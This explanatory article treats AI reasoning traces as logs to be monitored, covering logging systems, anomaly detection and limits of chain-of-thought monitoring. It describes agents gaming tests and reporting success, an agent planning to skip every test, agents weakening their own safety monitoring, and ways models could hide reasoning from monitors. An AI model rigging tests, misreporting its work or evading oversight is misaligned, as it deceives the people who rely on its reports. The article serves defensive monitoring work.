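# Monitoring AI Reasoning Traces as Logs: Anomaly Detection, Risk Scoring and Limits on Actions

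## What reasoning traces and program logs have in common

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text an AI language model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. In it the model typically restates the task, tries an approach, checks an intermediate result and chooses a next step, in nearly ordinary prose. A program log is the time-ordered record of events that software writes while it runs. Operators of websites, banks and data centres have relied on such logs for decades.

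Some AI developers now handle reasoning traces in a similar way. They store the text, search it for anything unusual and pass it to a monitor, which is a program or a second model that reads the text and flags or scores it. Developers could then use the score to delay or block the model's next action. How well this can work depends on what kind of record a reasoning trace is, which in turn depends on how a model produces it.

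### How a model takes in its own text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has turned into integers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so generating 200 tokens of text takes 200 runs.

The model produces its reasoning and its answer by this same procedure. The reasoning comes first, so all of it is part of the input when the model produces the first token of its answer. A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained to write out long reasoning before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good final result. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the reasoning usually takes from a few hundred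 to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by using tools. An early version came from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as queries to a simple Wikipedia interface. The reasoning kept track of the plan and the queries brought in facts. Coding agents run much the same alternation today, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lays out the steps for OpenAI's agent Codex:

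1. A program around the model, often called the harness, sends it the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder".
3. If it is a tool call, the harness (and not the model) executes it.
4. The harness adds the reasoning, the call and the result to the end of the earlier input, and queries the model again.

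The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. That can take hundreds of calls.

A model's reasoning stays in the input during a single task. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page, requires developers to send the reasoning back complete and unmodified with each tool result. After the final answer, practice differs. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers models that anyone can download, calls for dropping the old reasoning at that point. OpenAI's hosted models before GPT-5.6 also left it out of later turns by default, but its GPT-5.6 models keep it. A sentence of reasoning can therefore remain in the input long after the step that prompted it.

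### A failing test

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. A test is code that runs part of a program and compares the result with an expected value. The session below is invented, but its form is realistic.

| Step | Kind of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning | I need to see which test fails. Run the pricing tests. |
| 2 | Tool call | Run the tests in `test_pricing.py` |
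| 3 | Result | 1 failed. Price 19.95 with 15% off: expected 16.96, got 16.95 |
| 4 | Reasoning | Off by one cent. The code probably cuts off the third decimal instead of rounding. Look at the function. |
| 5 | Tool call | Open `pricing.py` |
| 6 | Result | The discount function calls `to_cents`, which eleven other functions also call |
| 7 | Reasoning | Changing `to_cents` could affect the other callers. Simplest is to set the expected value in the test to 16.95. Though 16.96 does look like the right price. |
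| 8 | Tool call | Edit `test_pricing.py`: replace 16.96 with 16.95 |
| 9 | Result | All tests pass |
| 10 | Final answer | The failing test now passes. |

The final answer is true, but the shop still charges the wrong price. Step 7 includes both the shortcut and the reason against it, so it could also have come before an honest repair, with an edit to `pricing.py` at step 8.

Real cases can be cruder. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes agents that received a partly written program during training and instructions to make all its tests pass. One wrote in its reasoning that it could define a function that skips every test, then submitted a code change that did this.

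### What operators do with a log

*A Survey on Automated Log Analysis for Reliability Engineering* (He, He and colleagues, 2020) describes logs as semi-structured text produced by logging statements in a program's source code. Its example is a function that sets a temperature. One logging statement prints the old and new values each time the function runs. Another prints a message only if the new value is above 50. A change from 42 to 61 therefore produces two lines, while a change from 42 to 45 produces one. If the developer had not written the second statement, the log would not contain its message at any temperature.

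A developer decides where to put each log statement and what it should print. He et al. report that hardly any strict standards govern these decisions, and that developers rely mostly on their own experience.

Operators search logs, for example for every line that mentions a particular customer or error code. They set up alerts, in which a rule or statistical model checks new lines and notifies someone when they look abnormal. They also use logs to investigate problems. In a survey of 54 experienced Microsoft developers cited by He and colleagues, almost all agreed that logs are a primary source for diagnosing them. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, also lists security incidents, fraud, audits and establishing baselines among the uses of logs. Operators sometimes let a log trigger a block. Fail2ban, a common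 open-source tool, scans login logs for repeated wrong passwords and has the firewall refuse the address they came from.

Much of this has to be automatic, because a large system can produce 50 gigabytes of log an hour.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Reasoning traces and program logs are both text written in chronological order. Both are incomplete, and both soon get too long for a person to read through, but a machine can search, count and classify their contents.

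In practice, reasoning traces and program logs can sit in the same file. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs. The logging framework supplies the structured parts of these logs, such as the type of each step and which step belongs to which, while user questions and model messages are mostly free text. The review compares logging systems on ten features, one of which is explicit reasoning, so an agent log need not contain any reasoning.

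In the shop's session, the tool calls and results are traditional log entries. The harness is programmed to record them, and the agent cannot edit a file through the harness without leaving a record of the call. The reasoning at steps 1, 4 and 7 differs from these entries in several ways.

No developer decided that step 7 should mention the test, and the model could have gone straight from step 6 to step 8 without anything malfunctioning. A trace that doesn't mention rigging a test is therefore much weaker evidence that no rigging happened than a missing entry in a program log would be. When a working logging statement prints nothing, the operator can be fairly sure that the event it covers did not happen.

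**Wording.** The temperature function always prints the same sentence with different numbers, so its lines are easy to search for. A model can express the idea in step 7 in many ways. One is "Update the test to match current behaviour", which an honest programmer would also write when the test really is out of date.

Programs and models both output their own records, but a developer writes the text of a program's log messages, while the same trained network that produces the monitored model's actions also generates its reasoning trace. Training that changes how a model acts can therefore also change how it describes its actions.

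A log line usually reports something that has already happened. The temperature is already 61 degrees when the message about 50 degrees appears. In the reasoning trace, step 7 comes before the edit, so an operator could in principle intervene before the edit is made. This is a large part of the appeal of reasoning traces.

**Effect on what follows.** Programs seldom read their own logs back, though a database may replay its log to recover after a crash. A developer who deletes both logging statements from the temperature function will get the same temperature as before. But if the developer deletes step 7 from the agent's input, the model computes step 8 from a different sequence of tokens. The resulting edit may or may not change, and in some experiments the model's action doesn't match its reasoning text.

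A reasoning trace that helps produce a model's behaviour could be better evidence than any log, because it would show some of the causes as well as the events. But it is better evidence only if the part of the text a monitor can understand is also the part that influences the behaviour.

### The 2025 case for reading the trace

The best-known argument that it often does matter is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper gives two reasons why a monitor might learn something from a reasoning trace, one much stronger than the other.

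Models sometimes have to write out their reasoning. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a token. A result computed in an upper layer cannot reach a lower layer during that pass. It can only get there if the model writes a token and takes it in again at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack has room for must therefore go through the written text at some point. Korbak and colleagues call this use of the text working memory.

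This shows that some of the information is in the text, but not that people can read it, since a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. In practice, models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and tend to keep using words roughly as people do. The authors combine these claims into the "externalized reasoning property", which is that a Transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory for hard enough tasks, and that humans can understand this chain of thought by default. If the most serious kinds of misbehaviour are also hard tasks, they should leave readable evidence. The authors think this is likely for misbehaviour such as sabotage, or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, because it takes planning and avoiding detection.

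The other reason is propensity: models often reason aloud even when they do not need to. Korbak and colleagues cite models that exploited flaws in their training tasks, manipulated data or followed malicious instructions planted on a website. These models often said so in their reasoning, in phrases as blunt as "Let's sabotage".

Training helps explain this frankness. Developers usually train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless. When reinforcement learning rewards only final results, the reward does not depend directly on the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things that training would have removed from an answer. The authors call monitorability fragile because this could change if developers start to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, and because new architectures might make written reasoning unnecessary.

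The shop's agent is an example of propensity. Replacing 16.96 with 16.95 takes almost no reasoning, and nothing in the architecture forces a model to write step 7 first. The same is probably true of the agent that skipped every test. Korbak and colleagues concede they cannot tell how much of the success of monitoring so far is due to necessity and how much to propensity. This matters because most of the everyday misconduct an operator would want to catch takes little reasoning to carry out, and only necessity offers much protection against a model that has some incentive to leave things out of its trace.

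They are open about other limits too:

- The trace is an incomplete picture of what the model computes. Even on a hard task the written part could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the model's internal numerical states.
- Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and there will be more of them as people trust AI systems with higher stakes.
- Future models may recognise that someone is monitoring them, and hold back or disguise what they write.
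- Where a task does not require written reasoning, a clean trace is not strong evidence of safety.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends monitoring as an addition to other safety work, not as a replacement for it. A post about the paper, with the same title, describes monitoring as a medium-term measure that might not scale to superintelligence. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, takes a similar position in an issue brief also titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief presents monitoring as one layer of defence among several and accepts that it will miss harms that need no complex reasoning.

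Whether the shop should treat its agent's reasoning as a log still depends on three questions, which experiments can answer better than arguments. Can a monitor turn text like step 7 into a risk score that separates the sessions that end in a rigged test from the many in which the model only mentions rigging one? Does reading the reasoning add anything to an output filter, which checks only the final answer, or to a monitor that checks the edit itself? And does the written reasoning influence the edit, so that a warning at step 7 is good evidence of what the model will do at step 8?

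## What is recorded, and who can read it

A monitor can score step 7 only if that step is logged. Logging it requires the shop to run code that captures the reasoning and the company that hosts the model to provide the text, and neither is guaranteed.

### How software records an agent's work

A developer can add recording code to the agent's own software, which engineers call instrumentation. In the shop's harness, this code could be a wrapper, a function called in place of the one that runs tools. The wrapper records the arguments, calls the original function and records what it returns. AgentTrace, one of the systems in the survey of agent logs by Wang and colleagues, automatically adds wrappers like this to an agent's methods.

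The developer can instead leave the agent unmodified and intercept its traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway that all tool calls must pass through. AgentSight, also in the survey, attaches small probes to the operating system and to the software that encrypts network connections. The probes capture the messages between agent and model and the agent's effects on the machine.

A wrapper has access to the agent's name and current step, but it records only what passes through it. If the agent runs a script that edits a file, the wrapper records the command but may miss the edit. A probe in the operating system records the edit, but someone then has to work out which agent and step it came from. Wang and colleagues found that most systems rely on instrumentation and only a few combine it with interception.

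Either way the result is a heap of separate events, which software then joins into sessions:

1. When a request arrives, the logger creates an identifier for the whole run.
2. Each operation, such as a model call or a tool call, gets a record with its own identifier, a start time and an end time. Engineers call this record a span.
3. The span also stores the identifier of the span that started it, its parent.
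4. If the work passes to another program or agent, the sender includes the identifiers in its message and the receiver goes on using them.
5. The storage system collects every span with the same run identifier and links children to parents, which gives a tree of who started what.

(Engineers call that tree a trace. It is a different thing from a reasoning trace, and it may contain no reasoning at all.)

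The survey's ten criteria for comparing logging systems concern where, what and how they log.

| Dimension | Criterion | What meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Execution | Events linked together as one run |
| Where | Invocation | Individual calls to models or tools |
| Where | Communication | Messages and handoffs between agents or components |
| What | Execution context | Which agent was acting, and its state as the work went on |
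| What | Input and result | The content of prompts, tool arguments and responses |
| What | Runtime metadata | Times, token counts, costs |
| What | Reasoning | Plans or rationales that the agent wrote out |
| What | Permission information | What the agent was allowed to do |
| How | Integrated instrumentation | Capture by code inside the agent's software |
| How | Boundary interception | Capture at a tool, gateway, protocol or system boundary |

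Wang and colleagues apply these criteria to 16 systems. Records of inputs, results and timings are common, while records of reasoning and permissions are rarer. In the survey's discussion, they name three systems that record permissions and two that record reasoning. One of those two is AgentTrace, and the other stores an intent, an observation, an inference, the evidence and any change of plan for each step. They explain that reasoning and permissions are recorded less often because a logger can capture inputs and outputs just by monitoring the running software, while someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning and tie each permission to the action it covers.

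Nobody can properly repair such an omission later. A system called Watson uses the rest of an agent's record to reconstruct reasoning the agent may have followed, but the result is an inference and can't replace what the agent wrote.

### One record from the shop

OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with software libraries, for collecting records of this kind from any program. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each call in which a model generates a response or requests a tool. The conventions are still in "Development" status, so field names may change.

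A message in this format consists of typed parts, such as text, a tool call or a tool's response. OpenTelemetry's Python library has a separate type for reasoning, which it defines as "reasoning/thinking content received from the model", so a monitor can find the reasoning without guessing which paragraphs contain it. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* list the input and output messages as opt-in. Unless the shop turns them on, its log will include the time and the model's name for step 7 but none of the text.

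Suppose the shop has switched them on. Steps 7 and 8 came from a single model response, so they share a record. The record below loosely follows the conventions, with invented values and plain field names.

| Field | Value | What a monitor can find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | run-5c21 | Which other records belong to this request |
| Span and parent | span 6, started by span 1 (the coding agent) | Which agent made the call, and on whose behalf |
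| Conversation identifier | conv-3310 | Which session to pause or review |
| Operation, provider and model | Chat; the provider's name; the model's exact version | Whether odd behaviour began with a new model |
| Start and duration | 14:02:31, 6.2 seconds | What came before the edit and what came after |
| Input messages | The request and steps 1 to 6 | What the agent had seen, including the expected price and any instructions planted in a file |
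| Output: reasoning | The full text of step 7 | Whether the agent weighed another repair, and what reason it gave |
| Output: tool call | Edit `test_pricing.py`: replace 16.96 with 16.95 | What the agent was about to change |
| Tokens | 3,100 in, 115 out | What the call cost, and whether text is missing from the log |
| Error type | None | Whether the model call itself failed |
| Permissions | May edit any file in the pricing project | Whether the edit was within the agent's authority |

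The shop added the permissions field itself, and the field makes a big difference to how step 8 is judged. The agent was allowed to edit tests, so its edit is bad work. If the shop had barred the agent from touching tests, the edit would be a violation, and a simple rule could catch it without reading the agent's reasoning.

The shop can use the token count to estimate how much of the model's output it never received. If the provider charges for 900 output tokens and the visible text comes to 60, the model wrote about 840 tokens that the shop didn't receive.

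This record was written before the edit was made, so it doesn't include the outcome. The harness writes another span when it makes the change, and "All tests pass" appears in a later one. No span records that 16.95 is the wrong price, so a monitor has to infer it. The best clue is the last sentence of step 7.

### Raw, summarised and encrypted reasoning

"Received from the model" is a looser phrase than it looks. What arrives in the reasoning field depends on who runs the model.

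Raw reasoning is the exact text the model generated. A developer who runs a downloadable model on their own machines always has it. When a provider hosts the model, the provider has the raw reasoning but may send the customer a summary instead, usually written by another model. A summary of step 7 might read "Updating the test's expected value to match how the function rounds". This is accurate, but it omits that the model wrote that 16.96 looks like the right price.

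A provider can also send the reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's harness stores the encrypted block and sends it back with the next tool result, and the provider decrypts it and puts it back in the model's input. This lets the agent continue its reasoning across many calls, but the shop's own monitor can't read it. A log could therefore have the reasoning field filled in on every record and still be useless for monitoring the reasoning.

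The provider, unlike these customers, can read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra refers to the company's own monitors of the chain of thought. Where customers get only summaries, the provider monitors the raw text for them by its own rules, and they have to take the results on trust.

### Why providers hold the text back

Providers say they protect reasoning traces mainly to prevent copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another, and a model's reasoning is especially good training material because it includes the steps as well as the answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation to extract protected reasoning, with the earliest activity in the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models until the models reproduced the reasoning,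 without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

OpenAI presents this as a safety matter too, because a copy can have the original's abilities in areas such as hacking without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed in November with defences and an internal experiment. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that the experiment compared student models trained on a teacher's exact reasoning with students given only its final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions. The students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, their advantage persisted after further reinforcement learning, at least when the students could use a lot of computing power for each answer.

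If students learn more from the exact text, then it contains something that summaries lose, which may be a problem for anyone who monitors summaries. The lost information may help a student learn to hack without helping a monitor catch a rigged test, so the experiment doesn't show that summaries are poor evidence. But it also doesn't support treating them as equivalent to the exact text.

The new defences seem to work, according to OpenAI's own figures. In automated attacks, the average success rate for extracting reasoning from an earlier request was 54% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The threat is real, since OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation.

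Some of the defences also restrict honest users. GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning is tied to the conversation that produced it, and if a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's interface drops the reasoning that came after. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent would still have changed the test if `to_cents` had no other callers. It can alter the result at step 6 and rerun the session from there, but the rerun won't include any protected reasoning that originally followed the altered message.

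Providers also have a safety reason, separate from competition, to hide reasoning from the public. Traces are useful to monitors because they are frank, but that also makes them risky to publish. A model that correctly refuses to explain how to make a poison may have gone over some of the chemistry before refusing, and OpenAI notes that extracted reasoning can reveal information that the final answer leaves out. A provider that cleaned up the reasoning for public view would risk making it less informative for its own monitors.

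### What this costs everyone else

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers lose access to reasoning text they are billed for and need in order to follow what an autonomous process is doing. He accepts that the text isn't always reliable, but argues that it is often the first sign of a process going wrong, and that without it a bad run continues for longer before anyone notices. This is one commentator's view and he offers no measurements, but it fits the shop's case, where step 7 comes before the edit.

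Outside evaluators have more access, but it has come with restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-6.2 Astra with access to its full reasoning traces. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the Institute to process those traces only with OpenAI's own models. The Institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

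Both complaints make sense. If a developer insists on its own monitor, an evaluator can't use the same one for every developer's models, as it normally would, and a difference in scores might come from the monitor rather than the models. The Institute also warned of correlated failures, since models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Its test gives some reason for concern, because the OpenAI model acting as monitor missed more violations with the full reasoning than without it, though OpenAI's account of the test doesn't explain why.

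Reading a model's traces also requires access to the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked both companies not to share their latest models with the Institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro. The Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so its access seems to vary by model.

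### Summarised histories and subagents

A log can be incomplete even when it records the raw text. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, many harnesses replace the older steps with a summary, often written by the model itself. If the shop's agent goes on to other work, its first ten steps might be reduced to "Fixed the failing pricing test", and the agent would then work from that sentence instead of the original steps. A logger that saves only the latest input will lose step 7. One that saves each record as it happens will keep it, but should also store the summary and the time of the switch. Otherwise an investigator may assume that the agent could still see the doubt about 16.96 after the harness had removed it.

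Subagents cause a different problem. A coding agent may pass part of its task to a subagent and get back only a short report. If the subagent rigs the test and reports "test now passes", the first agent's reasoning will be accurate but show nothing wrong. The evidence is in the subagent's records, and a reviewer needs a link between the two agents' records to find it. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems capture handoffs less consistently than local activity, and that detailed records from both agents are not enough if the relation between them is missing. Some systems do preserve this link. ReDel, for instance, lets agents start further agents, and logs each agent's creation and the messages between agents.

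### The privacy cost

Recording everything and keeping it would prevent gaps, but the logs would then hold any sensitive material that users and tools give the agents. The shop's pricing session contains source code. If the same agent investigated a complaint, the log would contain the customer's name, address and order history, and possibly the model's speculation about whether the customer was lying. Checking only the final answers for personal data would not be enough. AgentLeak, a study cited by Wang and colleagues, found that private information can spread through messages between agents without appearing in the output.

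Each model call an agent makes takes in the whole session so far, so a log that stores the full input of every call repeats the early messages each time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a session of 200 calls contains 200,000 tokens of distinct material, but the log contains 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million. A customer's address from the first message appears 200 times. Storing only what is new at each call avoids this, provided each call's full input can still be reconstructed from the log.

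Operators can also redact personal details before storage or delete records after a set period, but either may destroy evidence. If an agent sent a customer's address to the wrong company, for example, an investigator will want to know which address it was. The survey suggests withholding kinds of record one at a time to find out which ones a given analysis needs, and collecting only those. For reasoning traces, a sensible compromise might be to run the monitor on the full text immediately and keep the text only for sessions it flags. This would greatly reduce exposure, but operators could never recheck the sessions that the monitor wrongly let through.

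### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Ordinary programs don't delete their own logs unless someone programs them to. An agent with permission to edit files and run commands might do so for an innocent reason, such as clearing out a folder of old logs to free up disk space. Instrumentation is especially exposed because it is part of the software around the agent, and a coding agent may be working on that software. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour during internal coding tasks.

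The basic protection is to keep the records separate from the agent. The harness sends each record to another machine as soon as it is created, using credentials that the agent doesn't have. That machine accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Interception at a gateway also helps, because the agent can't access the gateway's code.

Operators can also make tampering visible by storing a hash with each record. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different code. The hash of record *n* can be computed as *h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁), where *r*ₙ is the record's content and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous record's hash. Altering record 6 then makes its stored hash wrong, correcting that hash makes record 7's wrong, and so on to the end of the log. An intruder with enough access could recompute the whole chain, so the operator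 keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere else to check against. Even if the record is unaltered, what the model wrote may not be a true account of why it acted.

Alerts need the same protection as records, because even a perfect log is little use if nobody receives the alerts about it. The agent should not be able to change the rules that trigger an alert or the list of people who receive it. A broken alert system produces no alerts, and neither does a period without incidents. To distinguish the two, the operator can insert a harmless test event at regular intervals and have a separate machine raise the alarm if the expected alert doesn't arrive.

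## Finding anomalies in logs and in reasoning text

Even with a complete log, the shop needs a way to choose which sessions a person should read. Operators of ordinary software often use statistics to make that choice. They build a model of normal records and flag as an anomaly any record to which the model gives a low probability. They don't have to describe faults in advance. But because the detector measures only probability, it can flag unusual records that are harmless and miss harmful ones that look normal.

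### From log lines to scores

Classical anomaly detection for logs has four steps. Du, Li and colleagues (2017), in *DeepLog*, built a system that does all of them:

1. **Parsing.** Software splits each line into a template and its values. "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes the template "Took * seconds to build instance" and the value 10. Since templates come from a program's logging statements, there is a fixed number of them.
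2. **Grouping.** Identifiers among the values, such as the number of a virtual machine, let the software sort lines into sessions. Otherwise lines from jobs running at the same time would be mixed up.
3. **Modelling.** DeepLog trains a small neural network on sessions from normal operation. The network takes in the last *h* templates and outputs a probability for every template that could come next.
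4. **Scoring.** When a new line arrives, DeepLog ranks all the templates by probability. The line passes if its template is among the top *g*, and DeepLog flags it if not.

More than one next event is often normal, so *g* is usually larger than 1. For example, a program trying to reach another machine may log either that it is waiting or that it has connected. Raising *g* reduces false alarms but increases missed faults.

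A line with a normal template can still contain an abnormal value, so DeepLog uses a second neural network for each template to predict the values and the time since the previous line. It flags a line if the prediction error is far outside the range seen on normal data. Du and colleagues twice slowed down the computer network while a cloud system was creating virtual machines, and DeepLog flagged the unusually long times in both cases.

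### How well DeepLog worked

The main test used logs from HDFS, a storage system, running on more than 200 rented machines. The logs had 11.2 million lines but only 29 templates. Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions, then tested it on 553,366 normal and 15,200 abnormal ones, with *h* = 10 and *g* = 9. They counted a session as flagged if DeepLog flagged at least one line in it.

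DeepLog missed 619 abnormal sessions and raised 833 false alarms. It caught 96% of the abnormal sessions (its recall), and 95% of its flags were correct (its precision).

The network did well partly because HDFS is a very repetitive program. The network's top prediction for the next template was right 88.9% of the time, and the right template was in its top five 99.8% of the time. A much simpler method, which only counts how often each template follows the one before, came fairly close, with 739 misses and 1,360 false alarms.

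Logs from Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer, were a harder test because many of the templates appeared only during certain periods. After training on the first 1% of the normal lines, DeepLog caught every anomaly but also flagged 40.1% of the normal lines, for a precision of 16%. Du and colleagues then simulated a user who corrected every false alarm, with DeepLog updating its network after each correction. The false positive rate dropped to 1.7% and precision rose to 82%. But with more than four million normal lines, the user would still have to make over 70,000 corrections, which is a lot to ask of a real person.

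These results are nearly a decade old, and many newer detectors use language models. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply language models to logs. About two-thirds of the work is on anomaly detection and parsing. Some of the newer systems read the raw lines without parsing them, so they don't need a fixed set of templates. The review still lists drift, the gradual change of logs as software and its configuration change, among the main obstacles to using these methods in practice.

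### The test edit as an anomaly

The shop's tool calls are regular enough for DeepLog's method. Suppose the shop turns each call into one of a few event types and trains a predictor on past sessions. After "run tests" and "read file", it gives these probabilities for the next event (the numbers are invented):

| Next event | Probability | Among the top 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit source | 0.60 | Yes |
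| Read file | 0.25 | Yes |
| Run tests | 0.10 | Yes |
| Edit test | 0.03 | No |

All other events share the remaining 0.02. With *g* = 3, the detector flags step 8, in which the agent replaced 16.96 with 16.95. With *g* = 4 it would miss the edit, and with DeepLog's default of 9 it would hardly ever produce an alarm on a log with so few event types.

The alarm also depends on how the shop defined its events. If the parser had produced a single template, "Edit *", and treated the file name as a value, edits to `test_pricing.py` and `pricing.py` would be the same event. The rigged session and an honest repair would then have the same sequence of events.

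Now suppose another user writes, "Members' discounts have no tests. Please add some." The agent runs the existing tests, reads `pricing.py` and edits `test_pricing.py`, as it should. The predictor's input is again "run tests, read file", so it gives the same four probabilities, and the detector flags the edit, this time falsely. No choice of *g* can separate the two sessions, because the detector receives the same input in both.

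Adding the user's request to the input would fix this case, because the predictor could learn that test edits are common when someone asks for tests. It would not help when a user asks the agent to fix a failing test that is out of date, perhaps because the shop has changed its discount from 15% to 20%. The request and the type of edit would be the same as in the rigged session. The sessions differ in whether the old expected value was right, and event types don't include that information.

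User corrections could even make detection worse. If someone marks the alarm about members' discounts as false, DeepLog's update raises the probability of "edit test" after "run tests, read file". After enough of these corrections, "edit test" will be among the three most probable next events, and DeepLog will not flag the next rigged test either.

Long sessions also make false alarms more likely. An HDFS session has about 20 lines, while an agent may make hundreds of calls. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session of 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The shop would therefore need a way to score whole sessions that doesn't treat every flagged step as an alarm.

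### Scoring free text

Reasoning traces don't have templates, so a detector can look for improbable tokens instead of improbable templates, using the probability a language model assigns to each token. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, which is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. In the table above, "edit source" has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and "edit test" has 5.06 bits.

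For a passage of *T* tokens, the anomaly score is the average surprisal:

*S* = −(1/*T*) × Σₜ log₂ *p*(*x*ₜ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, the sum runs over all *T* positions, and *c* is the text before the passage, such as the user's request and earlier tool results. Dividing by *T* keeps a long passage from scoring high just because of its length, but it also dilutes short anomalies. If 49 tokens have a surprisal of 2 bits each and one has 10 bits, the average is 2.16 bits, barely above the 2 bits it would be if all 50 were ordinary. A detector can avoid this problem by averaging over short stretches and keeping the highest result.

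The agent's own model is a poor choice for supplying the probabilities, because the agent produced its text by sampling from them. Text that the agent is very likely to write will have low surprisal, even if it is a plan to rig a test. A separate model, trained on traces from sessions that people have checked, would be a better standard of what is normal.

Even then, the score would probably miss step 7, because "Update the test to match current behaviour" is a stock phrase among programmers, and a model trained on a lot of code will assign each word a high probability. A harmless order number of 16 random hexadecimal digits, however, contributes 64 bits, because nothing in the earlier text helps to predict it.

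**Embedding distance** is less sensitive to wording. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passages with similar meanings usually get vectors that are close together. The detector stores the vectors of many normal passages. It then measures, for example, a new passage's average distance to the ten nearest stored vectors, and treats a large distance as an anomaly. "Set the expected value to 16.95" and "make the assertion match the output" share hardly any words, but their vectors should be close together.

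Unfortunately, texts can be similar in meaning just because they share a topic. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) ran into this problem in *Hodoscope* when they embedded agents' tool calls. The raw text of the calls can cluster by the software project the agent was working on instead of by what the agent was doing. They therefore had a language model first rewrite each call as a short description without the project's details, such as "search for relevant function definition".

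The shop could treat its reasoning traces the same way, so that step 7 becomes "change expected test result to match program output". But this may lose the doubt about 16.96, as may the summaries that some providers send, and that doubt is the only thing in step 7 that distinguishes this session from an honest update.

### Why reasoning is a harder case

Du and colleagues got their results from programs with a few dozen log templates. The Blue Gene/L log is their closest equivalent to reasoning text. New kinds of line kept appearing in it, and DeepLog without corrections flagged about 40% of its normal lines. Reasoning traces change in more ways than the Blue Gene/L log does. An agent may write about rounding errors in the morning and shipping labels in the afternoon, and both topics may be new to the detector.

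A new model version can change the style of every trace at once, so a detector trained on the old version's traces may flag large numbers of harmless sessions. Retraining the detector on the new traces can reduce these false alarms, but if the new version also rigs tests more often than the old one did, the retrained detector will treat the rigging as normal too.

A detector retrained on recent logs can easily stop flagging bad behavior once that behavior becomes common. Suppose that after an update the agent edits the test in 30% of the sessions that reach this point, up from 3%, and that most of the additional edits rig the test. Once the shop retrains its predictor, "edit test" will probably be the second most likely event, and the detector will no longer flag the rigged tests.

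DeepLog, by Du and colleagues, assumes that its training data come from normal execution, which for a storage system roughly means that nothing broke. For an agent, someone has to check that the training sessions contain no misconduct, which requires the judgment the detector was supposed to make unnecessary. DeepLog also assumes that an attacker cannot alter the log or change how the program writes it. Reasoning text doesn't meet either assumption very well, because the agent under suspicion writes it.

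Rare text is often harmless. An agent may try an unusual method, quote a customer's odd complaint or suddenly switch to another language. Zhong and colleagues make the same point about actions, noting that many patterns that distinguish one model from another are legitimate differences in strategy. An alarm from any of these detectors justifies reviewing a session, but usually not blocking it.

### Detectors built for agents

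Some researchers have avoided the problems of free text by modelling only the agent's tool calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this partly because whoever monitors an agent often has no access to its prompts or reasoning. A gateway can still record the order, inputs and results of the tool calls.

One of their test agents reads a patient's description of symptoms and suggests which hospital departments to visit. TraceAegis builds its picture of normal behaviour from past sessions, then checks new ones against it:

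1. It sorts the tools into levels according to the order in which the agent calls them. Tools on the same level, such as those for two different departments, can come in either order.
2. It cuts each session into short units that run down the levels, for example from recording a symptom to suggesting a department.
3. A language model merges similar units into rules, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
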